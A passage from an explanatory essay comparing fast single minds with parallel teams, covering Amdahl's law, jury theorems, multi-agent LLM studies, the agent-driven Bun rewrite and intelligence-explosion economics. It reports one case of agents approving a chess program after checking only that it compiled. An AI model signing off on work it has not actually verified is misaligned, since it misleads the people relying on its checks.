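times as fast as one worker would. Take a task of 100 hours, of which 10 hours must happen in sequence. Ten workers need 19 hours (the 10 sequential hours plus 9 for the rest), so they are about five times as fast as one. A hundred workers need 10.9 hours, which is about nine times as fast. Even a million workers can't finish in less than 10 hours. But a single worker who runs a hundred times as fast finishes the whole task in an hour, because speed also shortens the sequential part.

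Amdahl's law assumes the task stays the same size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with larger computers usually take on larger problems. A weather service with a hundred times as many processors can't make its old forecast a hundred times as quickly, but it can make a much more detailed forecast in the same time.

### Problems that are sequential all the way through

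Some tasks look sequential only because of the method used, and a better method lets many workers share them. If you add up a million numbers by keeping a running total, each addition depends on the one before. But if many workers add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, they need only 20 rounds.

Other tasks seem to have no such method. Rule 110, for example, is a system made up of a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. Eight rules determine each cell's value in the next row from its present value and those of its two neighbours. A separate worker can update each cell, but no worker can compute a cell in the next row until these three values are known. Nobody knows a general shortcut to the millionth row.

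*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that many important problems must be solved in sequence, and uses Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle, you can fill in many of the blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

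Their formal definition uses the width and depth of a network of simple calculations. Width is how many calculations happen side by side, and depth is how many must happen one after another. A problem is parallel if a network can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input's length, and a width that grows no faster than some power of the length itself. For an input of a million symbols, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400, so 400 dependent steps might be enough. Any other problem is inherently serial. Extra width can often replace depth in serial problems too, but the width may have to grow exponentially, which soon becomes impractical.

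The serial scaling hypothesis is that progress on some problems, such as planning a sequence of decisions, simulating moving bodies and answering mathematical questions, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. It relies on the widely believed but unproven assumption that some problems with reasonably fast solutions have no efficient parallel ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the hardest cases. An approximate answer is often good enough, and many practical cases may have parallel solutions. Mathematicians, for instance, often prove parts of a theorem separately, although in some proofs each step depends on the one before.

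### Could one fast mind replace a team?

In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace suggests that anything a collective intelligence can do, a comparable fast mind can do at least as well. A group needs a task it can divide, spends more effort on communication, and completes each part more slowly. A person running at a hundred times normal speed could do the work of a hundred team members in turn, without having to coordinate with anyone.

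Grace suggests, as a possible counterexample, that groups can do more productive thinking than one person because they often include people with different knowledge and approaches. She then discounts this, since a single fast system could also use different approaches at different times.

Her reply works better for knowledge than for points of view. At a hundred times normal speed, a five-year degree takes 18 days, so the fast person could train as a chemist, a lawyer and an engineer within two months. But someone who has spent ten subjective years developing a theory can't look at it again as a newcomer would. A language model can start again with an empty memory, but its parameters stay the same, so it is likely to keep the same blind spots.

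The comparison also assumes that engineers can choose between one fast mind and many ordinary ones. Much of the recent growth in computing power has come from processors that do more calculations in parallel. A company that can buy a hundred times as many chips still can't buy one that runs a long chain of steps a hundred times as fast. Running many copies may therefore be the only option, even for work that would suit a fast mind better.

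### Pooling judgements

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose each juror has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the right verdict, independently of the others. With three jurors, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to 64.8 per cent. With 11 jurors it is right 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 jurors 98 per cent. Condorcet's jury theorem also shows that adding jurors makes the majority less reliable when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of a 101-member jury is right only 2 per cent of the time.

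Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers ordinary questions correctly 90 per cent of the time but misleading ones only 30 per cent of the time, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A single copy scores 60 per cent on average, like Condorcet's jurors. A majority of 101 copies gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it scores about 50 per cent, which is worse than a single copy.

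Shared errors also limit what a group gains by averaging numerical estimates. If r is the correlation between any two members' errors, then n members are worth

1 / (r + (1 − r)/n)

independent ones. This is Amdahl's law with r in place of s. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth no more than ten independent estimators.

Discussion can introduce shared errors even when members start with different views. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language-model agents that had to agree on probabilities. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In a second, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. *Risk Analysis Techniques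 for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that groups of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, but some of these failures may be more frequent among agents.

### What coordination costs

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, gave the best-known warning about adding people in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brooks's law states that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training from the people who are already doing the work, and everyone then has more colleagues to keep informed. If each member of a team of n has to coordinate with every other member, there are

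n(n − 1)/2

channels of communication. Five people have 10 channels, ten people have 45 and fifty people have 1,225.

Suppose everyone on a team works 40 hours a week and spends one hour of that talking with each colleague. In a team of 20, each person has 21 hours left for other work, or 420 hours in total. In a team of 40, each person has one hour left, so the whole team does 40 hours of other work, the same as one person working alone.

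Organisations reduce the number of communication channels by restricting who talks to whom. If 39 people deal only with a single coordinator, they need 39 channels instead of the 780 needed for all 40 to talk to each other. But if each channel takes an hour-long meeting a week, the coordinator has 39 hours of meetings, and everyone else may have to wait for a decision.

Some of these difficulties are smaller for machines. Copies of a model don't need to train one another, because they all start with the same knowledge. But language-model agents usually communicate in text, which takes time to write and read and omits much of what the sender worked out.

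### How well do groups of people think?

In 1999 Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game on the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World team had a day for each move and played the one with the most votes. Kasparov would easily have beaten almost any of the voters individually. He won this game too, after 62 moves over four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

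The team did more than vote, however. Four strong young players recommended moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked with other players on an online forum to collect and check analysis. Some of the players also used chess programs. The game shows that a well-organised group can play far above its average member's level, but not how much of that strength came from the number of voters, since a small group of analysts with computers and a day per move might have done as well.

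Anita Woolley and colleagues tested groups more systematically in 2010. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. It was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from people's eyes and when no one dominated the conversation.

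Later studies disagreed about this. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between their groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data the same year and found little support for a general factor. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined data from 1,356 groups and again found a collective factor, which depended more on how members worked together than on individual skill. Organisation probably matters in small groups, but how much is uncertain. None of these studies compared a group with one person who had several times as long to think, which would be the fairest test of Grace's argument.

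### More scientists, slower progress

Science is the largest attempt to get better ideas by adding minds. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured its returns as the rate of progress in a field divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while economic growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41.

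The size of the fall in researchers' productivity depends on measuring progress in percentages, which treats going from a thousand transistors to two thousand the same as going from a billion to two billion. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added, researchers would appear to have become vastly more productive. Still, the number of researchers grew enormously and the growth rate did not, so extra minds didn't speed up progress in proportion.

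Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued about the reason. One commenter blamed organisation. By his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so the total hardly depended on the number of scientists. He thought that most good work goes unnoticed, however many people produce it, because scientists can read only a limited number of papers and attention goes mostly to people who are already famous.

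Others thought that earlier scientists had solved the easier problems. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first prize-winning experiment needed little more than a flake of the material and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfectly clean layers with wires in exact positions. The organisational explanation also seems to imply that science would progress as quickly if it shrank back to its size in the 1700s, and the physicist questioned whether it would.

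Most of the evidence fits either explanation, as one participant noted. Bloom's figures for computer chips favour the explanation that problems in that field have become harder, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on whose papers people read. In fields without such a clear measure, organisation may account for more of the decline.

The two explanations have different implications for machines. If the main obstacle is that scientists can't keep up with each other's work, a single fast mind that remembered everything it read would largely avoid it. If instead the remaining problems are harder, they would be harder for a fast mind too, and extra speed would also bring diminishing returns.

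### Teams of agents with more to spend

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a post by Anthropic, reports one of the best-known successes for teams of AI agents. A lead agent plans a search, gives parts of it to other agents that work in parallel, and combines what they find. On Anthropic's own research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single Opus 4 agent. When asked for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500 share index, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched for one thing at a time and failed.

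The team also used far more computation. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. In a separate test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The company concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. We therefore can't tell from the 90 per cent gain how a team compares with one agent that uses as many tokens.

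Early versions of the system were poorly organised, and some created 50 agents for a simple question. After a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Clearer instructions about who should do what reduced such duplication. But at the time, Anthropic considered most programming unsuitable for teams of agents, because it has fewer independent parts than research does.

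### The same budget for one agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra computation. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, and tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. The teams had four arrangements:

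- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** all the agents discuss the problem and try to agree.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, who can also talk to each other.

The table gives the average share of tasks that each arrangement completed.

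| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralised, 63% | Independent, 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | Decentralised, 35% | Independent, 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | Decentralised, 66% | Independent, 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | Hybrid, 51% | Independent, 44% |
| Typing commands to run a computer | 34% | Independent, 35% | Centralised, 28% |
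| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, 35% | Independent, 17% |

Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all the tasks and arrangements, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator could combine their findings. A single agent ran out of budget before it had looked at everything in depth.

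In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up budget the team needed for planning.

The small differences in the table mean little. Each model attempted only 20 of the software repairs and 20 of the computer-command tasks, so a score could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. The differences for finance and Minecraft are much larger, and in each case their direction is the same for all four kinds of team.

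Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is plausible, since a good agent leaves less room for improvement, but the evidence is weaker than such an exact figure suggests. The statistical term behind the threshold was no longer clearly significant once the researchers allowed for results from the same test being related. They also found that independent teams amplify errors 17-fold, but this figure refers to extra work in the agents' records. The share of tasks that teams failed rose by only about 10 to 30 per cent.

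In the researchers' fitted formula, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns they take, which is not far from the fourfold growth of Brooks's communication channels. With a fixed budget, larger teams therefore have less reasoning per agent. Teams of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents and worse with nine.

The researchers also tested Grace's exception for diverse knowledge on a small scale, trying 13 mixtures of different models on the web searches. With a coordinator, the mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model. In open discussion they gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. But these models had mostly learned from similar kinds of text, so they may differ much less in what they know than a chemist and a lawyer do.

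*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested Brooks's ideas on agents that build web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose again. But total use kept rising, and using fewer tokens per agent doesn't mean building a better application, so eight was not necessarily the best team size.

### Why teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 records of agents working together in seven publicly available systems. The systems failed between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Six experts read about 150 of the records to work out what had gone wrong, and a language model then classified the rest. Of the failures identified, 44 per cent concerned the system's design, 32 per cent misunderstandings between agents, and 24 per cent poor checking of results.

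In one example, an agent responsible for a phone app learned from the app's instructions that the username had to be a phone number. It didn't tell the supervising agent, which kept sending an email address and never asked what was wrong. In another, a team wrote a chess program and approved it after checking that the code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess.

Some common failures have little to do with teamwork. The most frequent was repeating steps, and another was taking actions that didn't match the reasoning the agent had just given. A single agent can make both mistakes, and the study didn't test single agents for comparison, so its high failure rates don't show that one agent would have done better.

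Experiments that changed a team's organisation but kept the same model are more informative. In ChatDev, AI agents play the roles of a software company's staff. Giving the chief executive agent the final decision raised the success rate by 9.4 per cent, and checking whether the program did what the user wanted raised it by 15.6 per cent. Cemri and colleagues suspected that better models alone would not solve the problems these changes addressed, but most of their data came from GPT-4o and other older models, and newer ones may need less supervision.

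### Translating Bun in eleven days

Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that by 2025 many developers had decided teams of agents were the wrong tool for focused programming. But such teams worked well on a much larger job in May 2026, when Jarred Sumner had Claude translate Bun, the widely used program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust can reject many memory errors before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to translate the 535,496 lines. Claude took 11 days, using about 50 workflows, each a repeated cycle of writing, reviewing and correcting.

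Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote a guide for the other agents from the results. He then tried the process on three files. When he started on all 1,448, the agents began interfering with each other within about two minutes. One temporarily set aside unfinished changes in the shared files, another restored changes, and one discarded changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the work among four separate copies of the project, with 16 agents on each. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

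Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the new code would release memory while another part of the program was still using it, then release it again. Copies of one model can evidently find some of each other's mistakes if they have different information and tasks. Sumner gives examples of errors the reviewers caught but doesn't say how many they missed.

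The job suited a team unusually well. Agents could translate most files separately. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, so the agents did not have to design a new product or decide what it was for. Bun also had a test suite with about a million checks, written in a language that didn't have to change.

The translation seems to work in practice. Sumner wrote that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had been using the Rust version since 17 June and that hardly anyone had noticed. The programmer Simon Willison found a Bun version number newer than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim (Willison, 2026). Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so most of the account comes from people with an interest in its success. Nobody repeated the translation with a single agent, and each copy of Claude also writes much faster than a person,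 so the 11 days don't measure the effect of the number of agents alone.

Amdahl's law still limited the speedup. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days, after which none of the new code compiled. The agents then took about 12 hours to fix roughly 1,600 compiler errors, and most of the remaining time went on getting the program to run, passing the tests and cleaning up. Even if enough extra agents had made the translation instantaneous, the project would still have taken about nine days.

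## Would faster and more numerous AI researchers produce better minds?

Translating Bun did not make Claude itself any better, but AI researchers that are merely fast or numerous could use those advantages to design a mind with a better organisation. Bostrom held that each of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others, and he called what a system can do by first building another system its indirect reach. He added that humanity already has the same indirect reach if people can eventually build any of the three.

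Equal indirect reach doesn't settle much in practice, because "eventually" could mean a week or ten thousand years. The important question is how much sooner fast or numerous researchers would find a better organisation, and what would slow them down.

### From human-level machines to greater ones

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument step by step in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

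Chalmers argued that greater-than-human AI (AI+) would follow within decades of human-level AI, unless something prevented it, because people would probably have built human-level AI by an extendible method. An extendible method is one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since nobody can improve the method to get geniuses. Copying a brain in software isn't clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy is only more like the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, since developers can improve the learning method or train for longer. By this reasoning, a sped-up copy of a human mind would still have to find another method to produce a mind more intelligent than itself.

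Chalmers's argument that AI+ would lead to AI++ assumes that a more intelligent machine is also proportionately better at designing machines. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the machines are nearly 11 times as intelligent after 25 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, no machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Machines could therefore go on improving themselves forever without an explosion, although nobody has a scale on which such percentages would mean much.

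Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about speed in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and machines as capable as people take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so the next two years of work take one year of outside time, the next two take six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, thought the laws of physics would probably rule out infinite speed. He also pointed out that this would be a speed explosion, which isn't necessarily an intelligence explosion.

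To separate the two, Hutter imagined a society of minds living in a simulated world on a computer that keeps getting faster. If the minds and their world speed up equally, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the universe outside seems to slow down. If the extra computing power goes into more inhabitants, each one stays as limited as before. The society may make more inventions per year. It might also become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter didn't think this was certain.

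If minds speed up but the world around them doesn't, they have more time to think about each observation. Hutter expected this to improve their decisions, though probably only up to a point, because they would have no more information than before. A fast AI researcher waiting for experiments is in this position. But these experiments are usually training runs, which, unlike drug trials, can be sped up with more computing power. The researchers also run on computers, so they compete with the experiments for that power.

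### Better ideas or a faster clock

In 1998, Max More doubted that a sped-up machine of human-level intelligence would soon design something smarter. People already have human-level intelligence, he wrote, and cognitive scientists had not yet designed anything smarter. A machine might think much faster than one scientist, he argued, but a community of scientists can divide the work. He concluded that speed would make no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

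This leaves open where better ideas come from. Scientists had been trying to build intelligent machines for about forty years when More wrote. At a million times normal speed, forty years take 21 minutes, so we can infer little from their failure about what the same scientists would achieve in a year of outside time at that speed. But More also noted that fast thinkers would have to wait for experiments. Since then, people working at ordinary speed have built machines that beat them at Go and settle open conjectures in mathematics. They had better ideas, including the transformer, but they also had far more computing power for testing those ideas.

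Robin Hanson, in his comment on Vinge, objected that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less. Computers had helped engineers for decades without making chips improve any faster, because the chips became harder to design. He argued that a faster clock is a one-time gain. If cheaper calculation raises the world's output by 10 per cent, the economy stays 10 per cent larger but doesn't grow any faster afterwards.

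Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument on a mailing list that September. Finney thought computers could run larger, more detailed and more realistic simulations than people ran in their heads, as well as faster ones. He suggested that computers might have had little effect on growth so far because their total power was small compared with that of human brains. He found it plausible that if computers got problem-solving methods as good as people's, and their total power became millions of times greater than humanity's, the ability to solve problems would grow by a similar factor. Laboratories might then produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them, so economic growth might be the wrong measure of progress.

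Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. He added that progress had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years even though brains ran at the same speed, and had hardly sped up over a century while computers kept getting faster. Even if progress depended on total computing power, he estimated that this would double about every two years, which might not be fast enough for the sudden change Vinge described.

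Hanson also replied to Yudkowsky's endless doublings that if researchers' total thinking speed determined how fast computers improved, doubling the number of hardware engineers should halve the time to the next doubling. He didn't think anyone expected that. The later finding that chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep the same pace supports him. Yudkowsky said he had meant the doublings as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. The loop Finney and colleagues were arguing about had therefore been running for years, and Sullivan saw no reason for it to become explosive.

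Hanson gives good evidence against a simple link between speed and growth, but it comes from a period when computers could not do research, so it can't show what happens once they can. Finney's condition, that computers first get methods as good as people's, is about organisation. According to Hutter, Hanson himself argued in 2008 that if machine intelligence brought a change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the economy might double every month or even every week.

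### When progress feeds on itself

Economists have since turned this dispute into a condition they can try to measure. Suppose researchers double algorithmic efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, the larger workforce finishes it in 75 per cent of the time the last one took. If every later doubling is shorter by the same proportion, all of them together take four times as long as the first. But if the next doubling takes three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows.

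The usual measure of this is r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If researchers lose nothing by working in parallel, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is greater than 1, progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. At those values, each doubling would take between 89 and 72 per cent of the time of the last.

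Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. It concludes that the first systems that can fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. Hutter had thought an intelligence explosion implausible with fixed computing power, however good the algorithms became.

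It is hard to tell from the historical figures how much progress came from researchers' thinking and how much from experiments, because laboratories had growing amounts of computing power for experiments throughout the period. If some of the progress came from running more and larger experiments, researchers who think faster but have no more computing power for experiments will achieve less than the figures suggest.

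### Thirty times the researchers, the same computers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as the product of two inputs. L is research labour, by people or machines, and K is the computing power for experiments. The simplest formula for combining them is named after the economists Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas:

F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

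F is the effective research effort, and γ is the weight of computing power. If labour and computing power have equal weights, γ is a half. If labour then rises 30-fold while computing power stays fixed, research effort rises by a factor of the square root of 30, or about 5.5.

In this formula, labour can always make up for missing computing power, though less and less well. A more general formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), lets economists vary how well one input replaces the other:

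F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). A value above 1 means that the inputs replace each other easily, and a value below 1 means that each is of little use without the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into the Cobb–Douglas one. If ρ is −1, which makes σ a half, the same 30-fold rise in labour gives

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/30) = 1.94

and even infinitely many researchers could not quite double the research effort.

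| How well labour replaces computing power | 30 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 12 times the effort | 330 times |
| Moderately (Cobb–Douglas, σ = 1) | 5.5 times | 32 times |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |

More researcher time can probably substitute for some computing power, because researchers with more time can plan experiments better, drop weak ideas before testing them, and learn more from small models. But an idea that only works in a very large model has to be tested at that scale, and more thought doesn't reduce the computing power the test needs.

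Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ was 2.58.

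They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. If a company's largest model takes ten times as much computation as the last one, the same computers can run only a tenth as many experiments of nearly that size. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the computation needed for the experiments and the main training run by the same factor. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

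The two estimates come from the same 27 observations, one per company per year, but lead to opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion. The data are also poor. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu assumed, from a single report about OpenAI, that experiments used a third as much computing power as training at every company in every year. By a later estimate, 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The error matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

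Another obstacle is that training a new generation of AI can take months, as Forethought points out. If each run takes three months and has to finish before the next begins, there can be only four generations a year, even if the researchers think instantly. Shorter runs would produce less capable models, at least until the researchers' methods improved enough to compensate.

People can be a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models two ways in which better technology helps research. Higher efficiency gives more AI research from the same computers, and higher capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose people must do 20 per cent of the tasks, and extra work on one task cannot make up for too little on another. Even if machines did the other 80 per cent instantly, people who spent all their time on their own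 share could raise output only fivefold. Running more copies of the same machine would not change that limit, but a machine that could take over half of the human tasks would raise it to tenfold. The choice between more speed and better organisation therefore also arises within the research process, though the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

### Three imaginary companies

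In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland suggested a way to think about automated research without settling on a formula. They compared three imaginary companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
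| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Average for a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | All equal to the world's 100 best |

NormalCorp is like a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp, included only for comparison, has the same computing power as NormalCorp but just a week to work. Most people would expect it to achieve far less in that week than NormalCorp does in a year. Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of a year. They argued that if losing so much labour would slow research so badly, gaining even more labour should speed it up by a similar factor. They thought AutomatedCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20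 times as fast.

Their best guess falls between the results of the two formulas. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp, before counting its researchers' greater ability. With equal weights, Cobb–Douglas gives AutomatedCorp 50 times the research effort, and the CES formula with σ = 0.5 gives it just under twice.

The argument assumes that AutomatedCorp's gain over NormalCorp would roughly mirror SlowCorp's loss, but it need not. SlowCorp has about 250 times less labour than NormalCorp. Its research effort falls about 16-fold in the Cobb–Douglas case, but about 125-fold when σ is a half. So someone who thinks that labour and computing power are poor substitutes can agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect AutomatedCorp to achieve little more than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland considered this objection, using the example of a wheat field that would yield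 far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* doubts that AI companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops being useful. Between 2012 and 2025, the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold and kept producing progress, even though the number of researchers did not grow to a similar degree. A commenter replied that the bottleneck is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. That number had not grown in the same way, the commenter argued, so the history doesn't show what happens when there are too few such experiments.

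Greenblatt answered, with low confidence, that automated researchers could aim for a smaller model. Using about a thousandth of the training compute would let them run many experiments near full size, but would set them back by the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter found this plausible, but asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which may have been too weak to learn such skills.

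The commenter's question is hard to dismiss, because the transformer's advantage over older designs also grew with scale. But small experiments can still be useful. Researchers can sometimes see a trend across several small models and extend it, and a team with 50 years to think would presumably get better at this. Nobody has run a laboratory with abundant labour and fixed computing power, so the guess of 20 times is based on intuition.

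### What AI contributes to AI research now

Tom Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the present feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. They asked whether progress would accelerate even if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their calculation has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To keep efficiency growing at the same rate, research effort must therefore double whenever efficiency does.
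- A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests.
- Those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, which requires a gain in research productivity of about 15 per cent for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent a point since companies introduced coding agents. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold, too little for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They called the calculation very rough and thought the loop was getting stronger.

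The conclusion is sensitive to the first step. Cunningham and colleagues in effect assume an r of 1. If r were 1.9, the top of the range from other studies, the required gain would fall to about 8 per cent a point, and the estimate of 9 per cent would be just enough. The studies don't measure quite the same thing, but a disagreement of this size is well within the uncertainty.

The estimate of 9 per cent is weaker still, because people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. In a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, respondents said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported that its own staff were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but merging more code doesn't necessarily mean making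 more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers a more capable model and measures what they produce.

The companies' own milestones mostly describe who does the work rather than how fast the research advances. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

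Anthropic announced the same month that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. Even if that 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that a project with the same mix of work would finish only about 1.35 times as fast.

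In an independent test published in July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and newer models may do better, but these cases show that agents can do all the engineering without producing research that experts accept.

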